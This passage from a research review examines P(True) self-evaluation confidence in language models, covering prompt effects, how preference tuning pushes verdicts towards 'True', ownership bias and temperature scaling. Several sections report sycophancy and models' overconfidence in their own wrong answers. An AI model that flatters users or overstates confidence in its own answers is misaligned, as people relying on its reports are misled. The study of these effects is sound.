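| 60% | 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68 |

These invented shares give figures close to Qwen-7B's 0.886 and 0.667, but they only illustrate the explanation. Phalod warns that his two benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so the contrast between them can't isolate one cause. The explanation also doesn't account for why summed likelihood ranked Qwen-7B's answers better than P(True) did on TruthfulQA, since a learned falsehood should have a high likelihood too. Part of the reason may be length, because summing favours short options, and the right and wrong options in a benchmark can differ in length for reasons unrelated to what a model knows.

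Kim and Kang have more direct evidence of shared mistakes. They took questions that a model had got wrong and asked for its confidence in different answers, without telling it who wrote them. Its confidence in its own mistake was on average 0.044 higher than in a mistake that a different model had made on that question, and roughly equal to its confidence in the correct answer. The difference is small, and these are again verbalized confidences. But when a model rates its own wrong answer about as highly as the correct one, its confidence doesn't help detect the mistake.

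The second run doesn't always repeat the mistake, because a true/false question can draw on different training text. Articles that debunk the claim about the brain often state it word for word and then call it false, which is close to the format of the P(True) prompt. How often this happens presumably depends on the topic, and a model is least likely to catch misconceptions that nobody has corrected in writing.

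### How the prompt for the likelihood changes the result

The likelihood of an answer depends on the text before it, and papers don't always use the same text. The main experiment of Kim and Kang measured how much this matters. Five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets and stated their confidence. The researchers then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its label as right or wrong fixed, and computed the averaged likelihood of that answer after several different prompts:

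| Text before the answer | Mean averaged likelihood | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", all in the user's turn | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, then "Answer:" at the start of the model's turn | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 with every prompt, which was much higher than that of averaged likelihood with the first prompt and lower with the last. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the prompt changed which score was better, and the difference was statistically significant in both directions. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

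Most of the change came from the instruction to keep the answer short. Asking for a probability made almost no difference to the ranking. This fits the earlier point about wordings, since an instruction-tuned model tends to answer a plain question in a sentence, which makes "Jefferson" an unlikely first word even if its confidence in that answer is high. When the prompt includes an instruction to give a short guess, the likelihood depends less on style and more on the fact. Base models have less of a fixed style, and their AUROC rose between the first prompt and the last in only 9 of 20 cases, though many of their answers were unusable.

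Kim and Kang didn't test P(True), but they did test averaged likelihood, Phalod's main baseline. Phalod's prompt ended with "Answer:" and didn't specify the form of the answer. On ARC-Challenge, averaged likelihood had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.56 for his three better models, close to the 0.568 in the first row. Some of P(True)'s large advantage on that benchmark may therefore come from the prompt he used for the likelihood. This is less certain because his prompt also listed the options. When Kim and Kang showed the options and asked for a letter, changing the prompt moved the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never changed which score was better. Phalod's models had to produce the option's text, so his setup falls somewhere between the two.

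Kim and Kang recommend that a system scoring its own answers compute each answer's likelihood under the prompt that produced it. Any threshold also has to be set using scores from that prompt, because the average score for the same answers in their tests ranged from 0.15 to 0.73 depending on the prompt.

### Keeping accuracy out of the comparison

Yang and colleagues address a different source of unstable results, the effect of accuracy on ECE and the Brier score. They compare models rather than confidence scores, but the same problem arises whenever two methods choose different answers, as in the comparison of P(True) with summed likelihood.

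Their simplest correction gives each answer a weight, so that the more accurate model's results have the same share of right answers as the other's:

weight of a right answer = target accuracy ÷ actual accuracy

weight of a wrong answer = (1 − target accuracy) ÷ (1 − actual accuracy)

In the earlier example, two models always had a confidence of 0.9. Their ECEs differed, at 0.2 and 0.3, only because the first model was right 70 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. Giving the first model's right answers a weight of 0.86 and its wrong ones a weight of 1.33 lowers its weighted accuracy to 60 per cent. Its ECE then rises to 0.3, and the apparent difference in calibration disappears.

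A second correction compares the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, and a third has both models judge the same pool of answers. Yang and colleagues compared larger models with smaller ones and thinking with non-thinking modes. When they measured confidence by P(True), the model with the better raw ECE kept its lead under all three corrections in only 30 per cent of cases. The figure was 27.5 per cent for both verbalized confidence and agreement between samples. Requiring the lead to hold under all three corrections is a strict test, and some of the original differences were small enough to reverse easily. Even so, a claim that one model has a better calibrated P(True) than another means little unless their accuracies are also given.

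Weighting would not change the AUROCs in Phalod's study, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right answers. His AUROC comparison of P(True) with summed likelihood is therefore safer than the comparison of AURC or ECE, but it still isn't fully fair, because one method may have chosen wrong answers that are harder to detect. A researcher could also solve this with the shared pool, by computing P(True) and both forms of likelihood for every option of every question and checking how well each score separates the right options from the wrong ones.

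## What preference tuning does to P(True)

Phi-2, the only base model in Phalod's study, was also the only one with a well-calibrated P(True) on both benchmarks. This is weak evidence that tuning harms calibration, because his five models also differ in size, training data and developer. A fairer test compares a base model with the instruction-tuned model that its developer built from it. Such tests show clear damage to P(True), but they don't show how much of it comes from preference tuning rather than other stages of training.

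### Towards "True" or towards the extremes

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, whereas reinforcement learning pushes them towards whatever earns the most reward. If "True" earns even slightly more than "False" in some context, the expected reward is highest when "True" has a probability of 1. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes this argument about PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods. It argues that DPO has a similar effect, because it widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses without regard to how often either should occur.

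RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which stops the probability short of 1. If β is the strength of the penalty, the verdict that maximises reward minus penalty is

new log-odds = old log-odds + (reward for "True" − reward for "False") ÷ β

DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. The table applies the formula to three verdicts that were calibrated before tuning, with β = 0.2. In the second column, raters, whether people or models, favor "True" over "False" by 0.2 points of reward, whatever the answer. In the third, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so if an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, "True" earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 more than "False" on average.

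| P(True) before tuning | After tuning, judges prefer "True" | After tuning, judges reward correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Preference tuning that favours agreement raises every P(True) score, while tuning that rewards correct verdicts without favouring either answer pushes the scores towards 0 and 1. Both make calibration worse. If every verdict followed the formula exactly, the order of the answers would stay the same, and so would AUROC.

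Ordinary preference data probably contains few true/false verdicts on a model's own answers, so most of any effect on P(True) has to come from training on other kinds of response. There are several proposals for how this could happen. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, cite earlier work which found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are right. They also cite a "preference collapse", in which tuning concentrates probability on the preferred response at the expense of alternatives that may be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score of zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better policy. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* argues more modestly that reinforcement learning on answer quality alone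 does not constrain self-evaluation, which can then drift towards a constant, overconfident score.

These are all reasons to expect preference tuning to damage P(True), but they don't let us predict how large the damage will be, or whether a bias towards "True" or a push to the extremes will dominate.

### GPT-3.5 in 2023

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, made the best-known case against P(True) in tuned models. They tested five models trained with RLHF, but they used P(True), which they call "Is True" probability, on only one of them, gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The questions were 1,000 each from TriviaQA and SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. These are some of the ECEs:

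| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is True" probability | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Label probability | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Verbalized, answer and number in one reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Verbalized, number in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Verbalized, two guesses, numbers in a second turn | 0.047 | 0.169 | 0.395 |

P(True) was worse than label probability, the frequency of the most common answer among ten samples, on all three question sets. It was also worse than all nine verbalized methods on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and all but two on SciQ.

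The comparison isn't quite fair to P(True), because the methods scored different answers. Label probability scored the most common of ten answers, which is likely to be right more often than the single sample that P(True) judged. With the same confidence, the less accurate set of answers has the higher ECE. The closest match to P(True) is the method in the table's fourth row, where the model gives one answer and then, in a second turn, the probability that it is correct. That method did better than P(True) on two question sets and worse on the third. Much of the advantage of verbalized confidence in this study came from asking for several guesses.

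The service didn't provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated P(True) from ten sampled verdicts. Their figures suggest that these verdicts rarely disagreed. When every score is exactly 0 or 1, the ECE and the Brier score are equal, since both are the share of verdicts that are wrong. On SciQ, both were 0.309 after temperature scaling, and they were within 0.006 of each other on the other two sets. Some of this is a limitation of sampling, since very confident answers usually tie at ten out of ten. Temperature scaling can't move a score of exactly 0 or 1, which would explain why it left the ECE on SciQ almost unchanged. (They describe the gaps in their ECE as squared, but squared gaps would hardly ever match the Brier score like this, so the figures are probably ordinary ECEs.)

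The argument about reward predicts scores at the extremes. But OpenAI never released the base model, so these results can't show that RLHF caused the extreme scores. The study's only base model was Llama 2 70B. Its chat version was generally worse calibrated, but that test used the likelihood of answers rather than P(True).

### Six models before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide the missing comparison. They took six open-weight models with public base and instruction-tuned versions and measured P(True) on MMLU exam questions. They ran the tuned versions both with the chat template and without it, in the plain format that they used for the base models. The ECEs were:

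| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.280 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.318 |
| Average | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |

Preference tuning made P(True) worse in all six models. Most of the decline comes from the change in weights, since the expected calibration error (ECE) nearly tripled before the template was applied. Adding the template improved P(True) in three models and worsened it in the other three.

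Gemma 3 4B accounts for much of the increase in the average, because it went from the best-calibrated base model to by far the worst-calibrated tuned one. Without it, the average rises from 0.111 to 0.214 with the template, which is about half the increase. The size of the increase evidently depends on the developer's training recipe, since both Gemma models had larger increases than any of the others.

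In this experiment, the models judged all four options of each question instead of only the one they would have chosen. A quarter of the answers each model judged were therefore correct, which rules out the distortion from differences in the models' accuracy that Yang and colleagues found in other comparisons.

The four-option design also shows that tuning moved the scores towards "True" and didn't just make them more extreme. One option per question is right, so the four values of P(True) should add up to about 1. For the tuned models, with each option presented as the model's own answer, they added up to at least 1.98 on average. The average score can't differ from the share of right answers by more than the ECE, so the base models' average P(True) was at most 0.25 + 0.096 = 0.346, which gives a total of less than 1.4. Gemma 3 4B is the clearest case among the tuned models. Its ECE was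 0.655, and a model that always answered "True" would have an ECE of 0.75 here.

Tuning also worsened calibration when confidence was read from the probabilities of the option letters instead of from a verdict. On the same benchmark, the average ECE of the letter probabilities rose by 0.158, from 0.062 in the base models to 0.220 in the tuned models with the template, compared with a rise of 0.191 for P(True).

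### Why P(True) lost in one study and won in the other

P(True) had a lower ECE than a verbalized percentage in all 18 comparisons by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. For the tuned models with the template, ECE averaged 0.288 for P(True) and 0.608 for the percentage. P(True) also did better than phrases such as "somewhat high" in every case except the two tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B. This seems to contradict the 2023 results.

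The main reason is probably the choice of answers. Tian and colleagues scored the answer that the model gave, whereas three quarters of the answers in the newer study are wrong options that the model may never have picked. An invented model shows how much this matters. It picks the right option 80 per cent of the time, and its two confidence scores are constant for picked options and for rejected ones:

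| | P(True) | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the option it picked (80% right) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Score for each option it rejected (7% right) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| ECE, picked options only | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| ECE, all four options | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Verbalized confidence comes out ahead when the test counts only the options the model picked, but falls far behind when all four count. The four-option test penalises a score for being too high on answers the model would reject, which matters when choosing between candidate answers or checking answers from another source. A test like the one from 2023 is more relevant when the only aim is to judge how far to trust the model's own reply.

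The two studies also obtained the verbalized scores differently. In the 2023 study, the models wrote their confidence as text. In the newer study, a program compared the probabilities of all the permitted replies, from 0 to 100 per cent, and chose the most probable one after correcting for replies that are likely in any context. That may not be the number the model would have written. The newer study also read P(True) directly from token probabilities, which preserves differences that ten samples would hide. It tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the results might have differed even if the methods had matched.

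### Which stage of training does the harm

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT, also called instruction tuning) and preference tuning, many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as maths problems. Comparing the base model with the final one can't separate the effects of these stages. Developers' reports don't help much either, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

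Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute the loss of calibration to instruction tuning. They trained LLaMA-7B on instructions with responses and measured its ECE during training. Calibration generally got worse as training continued. It worsened most with Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, and less with a more varied set written by volunteers. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model for three passes through the data, and the ECE didn't rise significantly.

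This is weaker evidence that RLHF is harmless than it seems. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues ran the RLHF stage with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. LoRA had prevented most of the damage in their instruction-tuning experiments, so RLHF may have looked harmless because LoRA limited how far training could change the model. They also measured the probabilities of ordinary next tokens, of the first token of a name and of option letters, but not P(True).

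More recent evidence suggests that every stage contributes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published a version after each stage. The model answered 22,267 factual questions, and an answer counted as confident if its length-averaged likelihood was at least 0.95:

| Version | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
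|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

If the score were calibrated, at most 5 per cent of the confident answers would be wrong. Only the base model meets this standard. SFT caused the largest relative increase in confident errors, about fourfold, but DPO added the largest number. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length can't explain the trend.

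These figures need some caution because the paper's tables are inconsistent. In one, tuning lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.3 to 41.6 per cent, but in another it raises accuracy on both question sets that make up the total. The figures are also based on answer likelihood, which can rise simply because a tuned model varies its phrasing less. That would affect P(True) much less.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar effect from reinforcement learning on checkable answers alone. During GRPO training, the average confidence of Qwen3-8B rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Scores this close together make it hard to tell which answers are doubtful and which are likely to be correct.

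*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) also provides indirect evidence about the shift towards "True". It tested how far models agree with an opinion stated in the prompt, using four open pipelines with published checkpoints. Agreement rose during post-training in all four. The sharpest rise came at the DPO stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, where the effect of the stated opinion went from 19 to 42 on the paper's scale. A model that has learned to agree with opinions might also say "True" to proposed answers more readily. But a P(True) prompt proposes an answer without endorsing it, so the tendency could be much weaker there.

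### A yes/no score after DPO and reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They asked models "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No." and took the normalised probability of "Yes", which is P(True) with a different prompt.

They first tested five instruction-tuned models. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of this score was between 0.75 and 0.86, so it still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the ECEs were poor, from 0.18 to 0.41. The scores of one of these models, Qwen3-4B, had become extreme, as another experiment shows. A program looked up documents whenever the score for an answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25.0 to 30.6 per cent, so fewer than 6 per cent of the answers had a score between those two values. About 69 per cent scored 0.9 or more,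 although only 54 per cent of all the answers were right. At least 15 per cent of the questions therefore got a wrong answer with a score of 0.9 or higher.

Xie and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3-4B further with GRPO and with DPO, on the same data. Three of their seven test sets used the yes/no score:

| Measure | Version | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TriviaQA with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
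| Accuracy | Starting model | 92.5% | 54.2% | 72.7% |
| Accuracy | After GRPO | 94.2% | 54.4% | 73.4% |
| Accuracy | After DPO | 93.8% | 53.3% | 72.0% |
| ECE | Starting model | 0.069 | 0.255 | 0.158 |
| ECE | After GRPO | 0.052 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
| ECE | After DPO | 0.047 | 0.172 | 0.123 |
| AUROC | Starting model | 0.773 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| AUROC | After GRPO | 0.799 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| AUROC | After DPO | 0.629 | 0.851 | 0.850 |

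The ECE fell in every column, although according to the paper's abstract GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECEs to higher accuracy. That could explain the drop on GSM8K, but it can't explain the one on TriviaQA, where accuracy changed by less than one point while the ECE fell by 0.06 after GRPO and 0.08 after DPO.

The evidence that preference tuning harms P(True) is that it ranked answers less accurately after DPO. On GSM8K, its AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629, which a uniform shift of the scores could not cause. But only about 6 per cent of the GSM8K answers were wrong, so this AUROC depends on few wrong answers. GRPO improved the ranking slightly on all three sets.

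Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of ordinary preference tuning. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so any damage from that stage was present at the start. The extra training data also included yes/no judgements of answers, which ordinary preference data mostly lacks. A third copy, trained with SFT on the same data, ended up much better calibrated than the other two. This is evidence against a simple rule that SFT is the harmful stage, and suggests that the content of the training examples matters as much as the method.

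*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares models' confidence before, during and after their chain of reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning were poorly calibrated before reasoning, but their confidence after reasoning was the most useful for picking out reliable answers. If the same is true of verdicts, P(True) could look much worse when taken at the first token than after the model has reasoned about the answer.

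None of these studies measures P(True) at each stage from a base model to its final release, so we don't know how much of the damage preference tuning causes. Testing this would take little compute, because Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 both have public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. A researcher could give every checkpoint the same true/false prompt and the same pool of answers. The average score at each stage would show where the shift towards "True" begins.

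## Judging an answer as its own or as a user's

A chat template labels each piece of text as coming from the user or the assistant, so a tuned model may judge the same answer differently depending on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with the tuned versions of their six models. P(True) was higher when the template presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the answer as part of the user's message. They call this difference ownership bias.

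### One answer in two positions

For each MMLU question, they put each of the four options in both positions. The table outlines the two prompts, with the wording they used for verbalized percentages:

| Part of the prompt | Answer presented as the model's | Answer presented as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "Answer the following multiple-choice question." | "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)." |
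| Question and options | In the user's message | In the user's message |
| Answer, such as "Answer: B" | In a reply from the assistant | In the user's message, below the options |
| Request for confidence | In a second user message, about "your answer" | At the end of the same user message, about "the answer" |

The P(True) prompts ask for a verdict instead of a percentage. These were the results on MMLU:

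| Model | Rise in P(True) when the answer is "own" | ECE, user's | ECE, own | Brier score, user's | Brier score, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.233 | 0.192 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.212 | 0.214 | 0.204 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.070 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.150 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.312 | 0.403 | 0.655 | 0.399 | 0.652 |
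| Gemma 3 27B | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.318 | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Average | 0.158 | 0.190 | 0.288 | 0.208 | 0.297 |

On average, presenting an answer as the model's own rather than a user's raised P(True) by 15.8 points, the ECE by 0.098 and the Brier score by 0.088. P(True) rose significantly in every model, with increases ranging from 7 points for Qwen3 30B to 31 for Gemma 3 4B.

A higher P(True) doesn't always mean worse calibration. Qwen3 4B's scores rose by 16 points while its ECE hardly changed. This can happen if a model goes from underconfident to overconfident. With a quarter of the answers right, for example, an average P(True) of 0.17 and one of 0.33 both differ from the accuracy by 0.08.

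### Other questions and GPT-5.2

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and an open-ended version of MMLU that doesn't list the options. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the original MMLU questions. The table shows how much each figure rose when the answer was presented as the model's own, averaged over the six models except in the last row. The last two columns show verbalized confidence, with phrases converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

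| Test | P(True) | ECE of P(True) | Brier score of P(True) | Verbalized percentage | Verbalized phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.158 | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| GSM8K | 0.195 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.094 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.077 | 0.042 | 0.112 | 0.222 |

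On both versions of MMLU, P(True) moved less than verbalized confidence. On GSM8K it moved the most, so it isn't generally the more resistant score. The GSM8K result is an average over models whose shifts ranged from 2 points for Gemma 3 27B to 37 for Llama 3.1 70B.

The ECE of P(True) was higher for "own" answers in all 24 combinations of open model and question set, and the difference was significant in 19 of them. For GPT-5.2, the rises in P(True) and its ECE were significant, but the rise in the Brier score was not.

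No independent group appears to have repeated this experiment with P(True). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the result in their later position paper but add no new experiments.

### Four scores that should add up to 100 per cent

The same bias appears in the scores for a question's four options, which should add up to 100 per cent. Across the three ways of measuring confidence, the average totals ranged from about 198 to 315 per cent when the options were presented as the model's own, and from about 135 to 243 per cent when presented as the user's.

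The P(True) totals are the lowest in each range, 198 and 135 per cent. They differ by 63 points, four times the average rise of 15.8 points, and neither of the other methods fits them. The average P(True) for a single option was about 50 per cent in one position and 34 per cent in the other, when it should be 25 per cent.

The total is a useful check because it doesn't require knowing which option is right, but it can miss serious errors. A model that gave 100 per cent to a wrong option and 0 to the rest would pass. When answers are presented as the user's, the average P(True) is only 9 points too high, yet the average ECE is 0.190. More than half of the remaining error must come from scores that are too high in some places and too low in others, which partly cancel out in the total.

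### Options the model would have rejected

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret the bias as a form of self-consistency: if the model gave an answer, it must have been confident in it, or it would have given a different one. This is reasonable if the model did choose the answer. The six tuned models picked the right letter for 73 per cent of the MMLU questions on average, so an option that a model picked has an average chance of 73 per cent of being right, compared with 9 per cent for each of the three it rejected.

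But the experiment presented all four options as the model's own, so three prompts in four attributed to the model an answer it would not have picked. A model that relied only on this label would give every option about 73 per cent, for a total of 292. The actual total of 198 suggests that the label influenced the models' judgements but did not determine them.

Some of the loss of calibration on MMLU therefore comes from false information in the prompt. In normal use, the model did write the answer, so some extra confidence may be justified. The open-ended version of MMLU is closer to normal use, because it has no list of options and the paper describes the answers as self-generated. On this version, P(True) rose about half as much, and the ECE rose by 0.063, or by only 0.04 without Gemma 3 4B. P(True) could have risen less partly because a model already gives its real answers high scores,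 which leaves less room for a rise.

Other evidence shows that models don't accept every answer labelled as their own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was even, then gave it a chance to change its answer. When they secretly replaced its answer with the wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when they left the answer alone. The task was very easy, so the model could detect the mistake, but on a hard exam question it has less knowledge to weigh against the label.

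### Sycophancy predicts the opposite

P(True) scores were lower in every model when the answer was in the user's message. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, should raise those scores, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that it is not the dominant factor.

This is a good argument against sycophancy as the cause of the difference, but the experiment was unlikely to elicit much sycophancy because the user's message contains an answer without endorsing it. The model might still give Monroe a higher P(True) if the user wrote "I'm sure it was James Monroe." Sycophancy could also be lowering the scores for "own" answers, because a user who asks whether a reply is correct may seem to doubt it. In that case, the ownership bias would be larger than the measured difference.

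In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues found that a model can be overconfident in its own answer and still lose confidence in it too easily when someone disagrees. Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the latitudes of cities and then received advice, supposedly from another model. Seeing its earlier answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21. When the answer was hidden, advice against it moved the model's confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. These confidences are rescaled probabilities of the option letters, so the figures don't apply directly to P(True).

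### The label or the wording

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their two prompts differ only in the position of the answer. But the prompts for verbalized confidence also have different opening lines, and one asks about "your answer" while the other asks about "the answer". Any similar differences between the P(True) prompts could account for part of the 15.8 points.

Wording can have effects of this size. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that asking AI agents to search for bugs before estimating whether a coding task had succeeded cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But the agents also took nearly twice as many steps, so the improvement may come from the extra checking. Replacing "your" with "the" is a much smaller change. In tests by Xia and colleagues, rewording the instructions typically moved P(True) by well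 under 15.8 points, though the true/false question itself stayed the same.

Two other experiments suggest that attribution matters even when the content stays the same. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5 per cent when it could not. The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested whether seven models changed an answer when shown arguments against it. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate of changes for all seven, by 7.1 points on average. Ownership made the models less stable here because the argument attributed to them opposed their current answer.

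Both of those experiments stated the attribution in words. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, changed only the position of the text. A wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and the test was whether the model went on to reach the right answer. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

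For example, a model that recovers from 60 per cent of the user's errors but only 21 per cent of its "own" has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots.

The effect on P(True) is probably much weaker than the 64.5 per cent blind spot would suggest, because a P(True) prompt always asks for a verdict, while nothing in Tsui's test asks the model to check its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Still, the experiments suggest that both the position of an answer and the words that describe it can affect the score. Testing "your answer" and "the answer" in each of the two positions would show how much position and wording each contribute to the bias in P(True).

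### What a model can know about authorship

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues noted that their models could not distinguish text they had written from text someone else had supplied. The prompt called the answer a "proposed answer" and did not say who had written it. The researchers suggested that this ambiguity might make self-evaluation harder.

A chat template doesn't solve this problem because it only supplies a label, and anyone who controls the prompt can put any text under the assistant's label, as the MMLU experiment did. The label does affect models' internal activations. Tsui measured how these activations differed in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B when the same error appeared under the user's label and under the assistant's. Subtracting this difference while a model processed an error under the assistant's label made the model correct the error more often.

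Ownership bias is therefore separate from the difficulty models have in judging their own samples. Kadavath and colleagues found that difficulty without labelling the answers, and Kim and Kang found that models were slightly more confident in their own wrong answers even when they weren't told who wrote them. Both effects come from the content of the answer rather than its label.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

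The proposed remedy is to let the model answer as usual, then copy the question and answer into a new user message and ask for P(True) there. This requires no training or access to the weights. Telling the model to be impartial may be a poor substitute. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that instructions to be "neutral and unbiased" did little to stop models from associating their own names with positive words, although judging answers is a very different task.

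On MMLU, the remedy removed about half of the difference in ECE between the tuned models and their base versions. The average ECE fell from 0.288 to 0.190, compared with 0.096 for the base models. Both Llama models ended up slightly better calibrated than their base versions, but Gemma 3 4B still had an ECE of 0.403, compared with 0.021 before tuning.

Even with the remedy, only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B had better Brier scores than a constant score of 0.25 for every option would get. That baseline is 0.1875, because a quarter of the answers are right. Gemma's ECE and Brier score are almost equal, which suggests that nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1. If so, about 40 per cent of its verdicts were wrong, while a model that always answered "False" would be wrong only 25 per cent of the time.

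Changing the label also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. When Tsui presented errors that models had made naturally as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. The artificial errors in the main test were much easier to catch.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it's unclear whether the remedy helps P(True) rank right answers above wrong ones or mainly lowers scores that were too high. The remedy prevents the model from reusing cached computation from the original conversation, which matters mainly for long answers.

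## Correcting a miscalibrated P(True)

Presenting the answer as the user's needs no labelled data, but it still left the tuned models with about twice the ECE of their base versions on average. Someone with a set of answers marked right or wrong can improve calibration further, either by fitting a formula that adjusts the scores or by training the model to judge answers better.

### Dividing the log-odds by a temperature

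Temperature scaling divides logits by a fitted number T. For a score normalised over two words, that means dividing the log-odds z:

corrected P(True) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z ÷ T))

At T = 2.5, log-odds of 4 become 1.6, so a score of 0.98 becomes 0.83, and a score of 0.02 becomes 0.17. To find T, a program tries different values on the labelled answers and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty, which is −log(score) for a right answer and −log(1 − score) for a wrong one.

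How well temperature scaling works depends on how preference tuning changed the scores. In the earlier invented example, scores of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70 became 0.01, 0.50 and 0.95 when judges rewarded correct verdicts. A temperature of 3.3 turns these into 0.21, 0.50 and 0.70, close to the original values. But when judges preferred "True" whatever the answer, the original scores became 0.40, 0.73 and 0.86. No temperature can bring 0.73 back to 0.50, because 0.73 has positive log-odds, and dividing them by T never gives zero, the log-odds of 0.50.

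Dividing every log-odds by the same T also keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Temperature scaling therefore can't reverse the fall in AUROC that Xie and colleagues measured on GSM8K after DPO. (The order can change if the score is a share of the whole vocabulary, because the temperature then also affects how much probability goes to words other than "True" and "False".)

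### One temperature for an RLHF model

Kadavath and colleagues tried temperature scaling in a quick experiment on models they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models looked very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. Using the same value for all three is helpful because fitting a new temperature for each task would require new labels each time.

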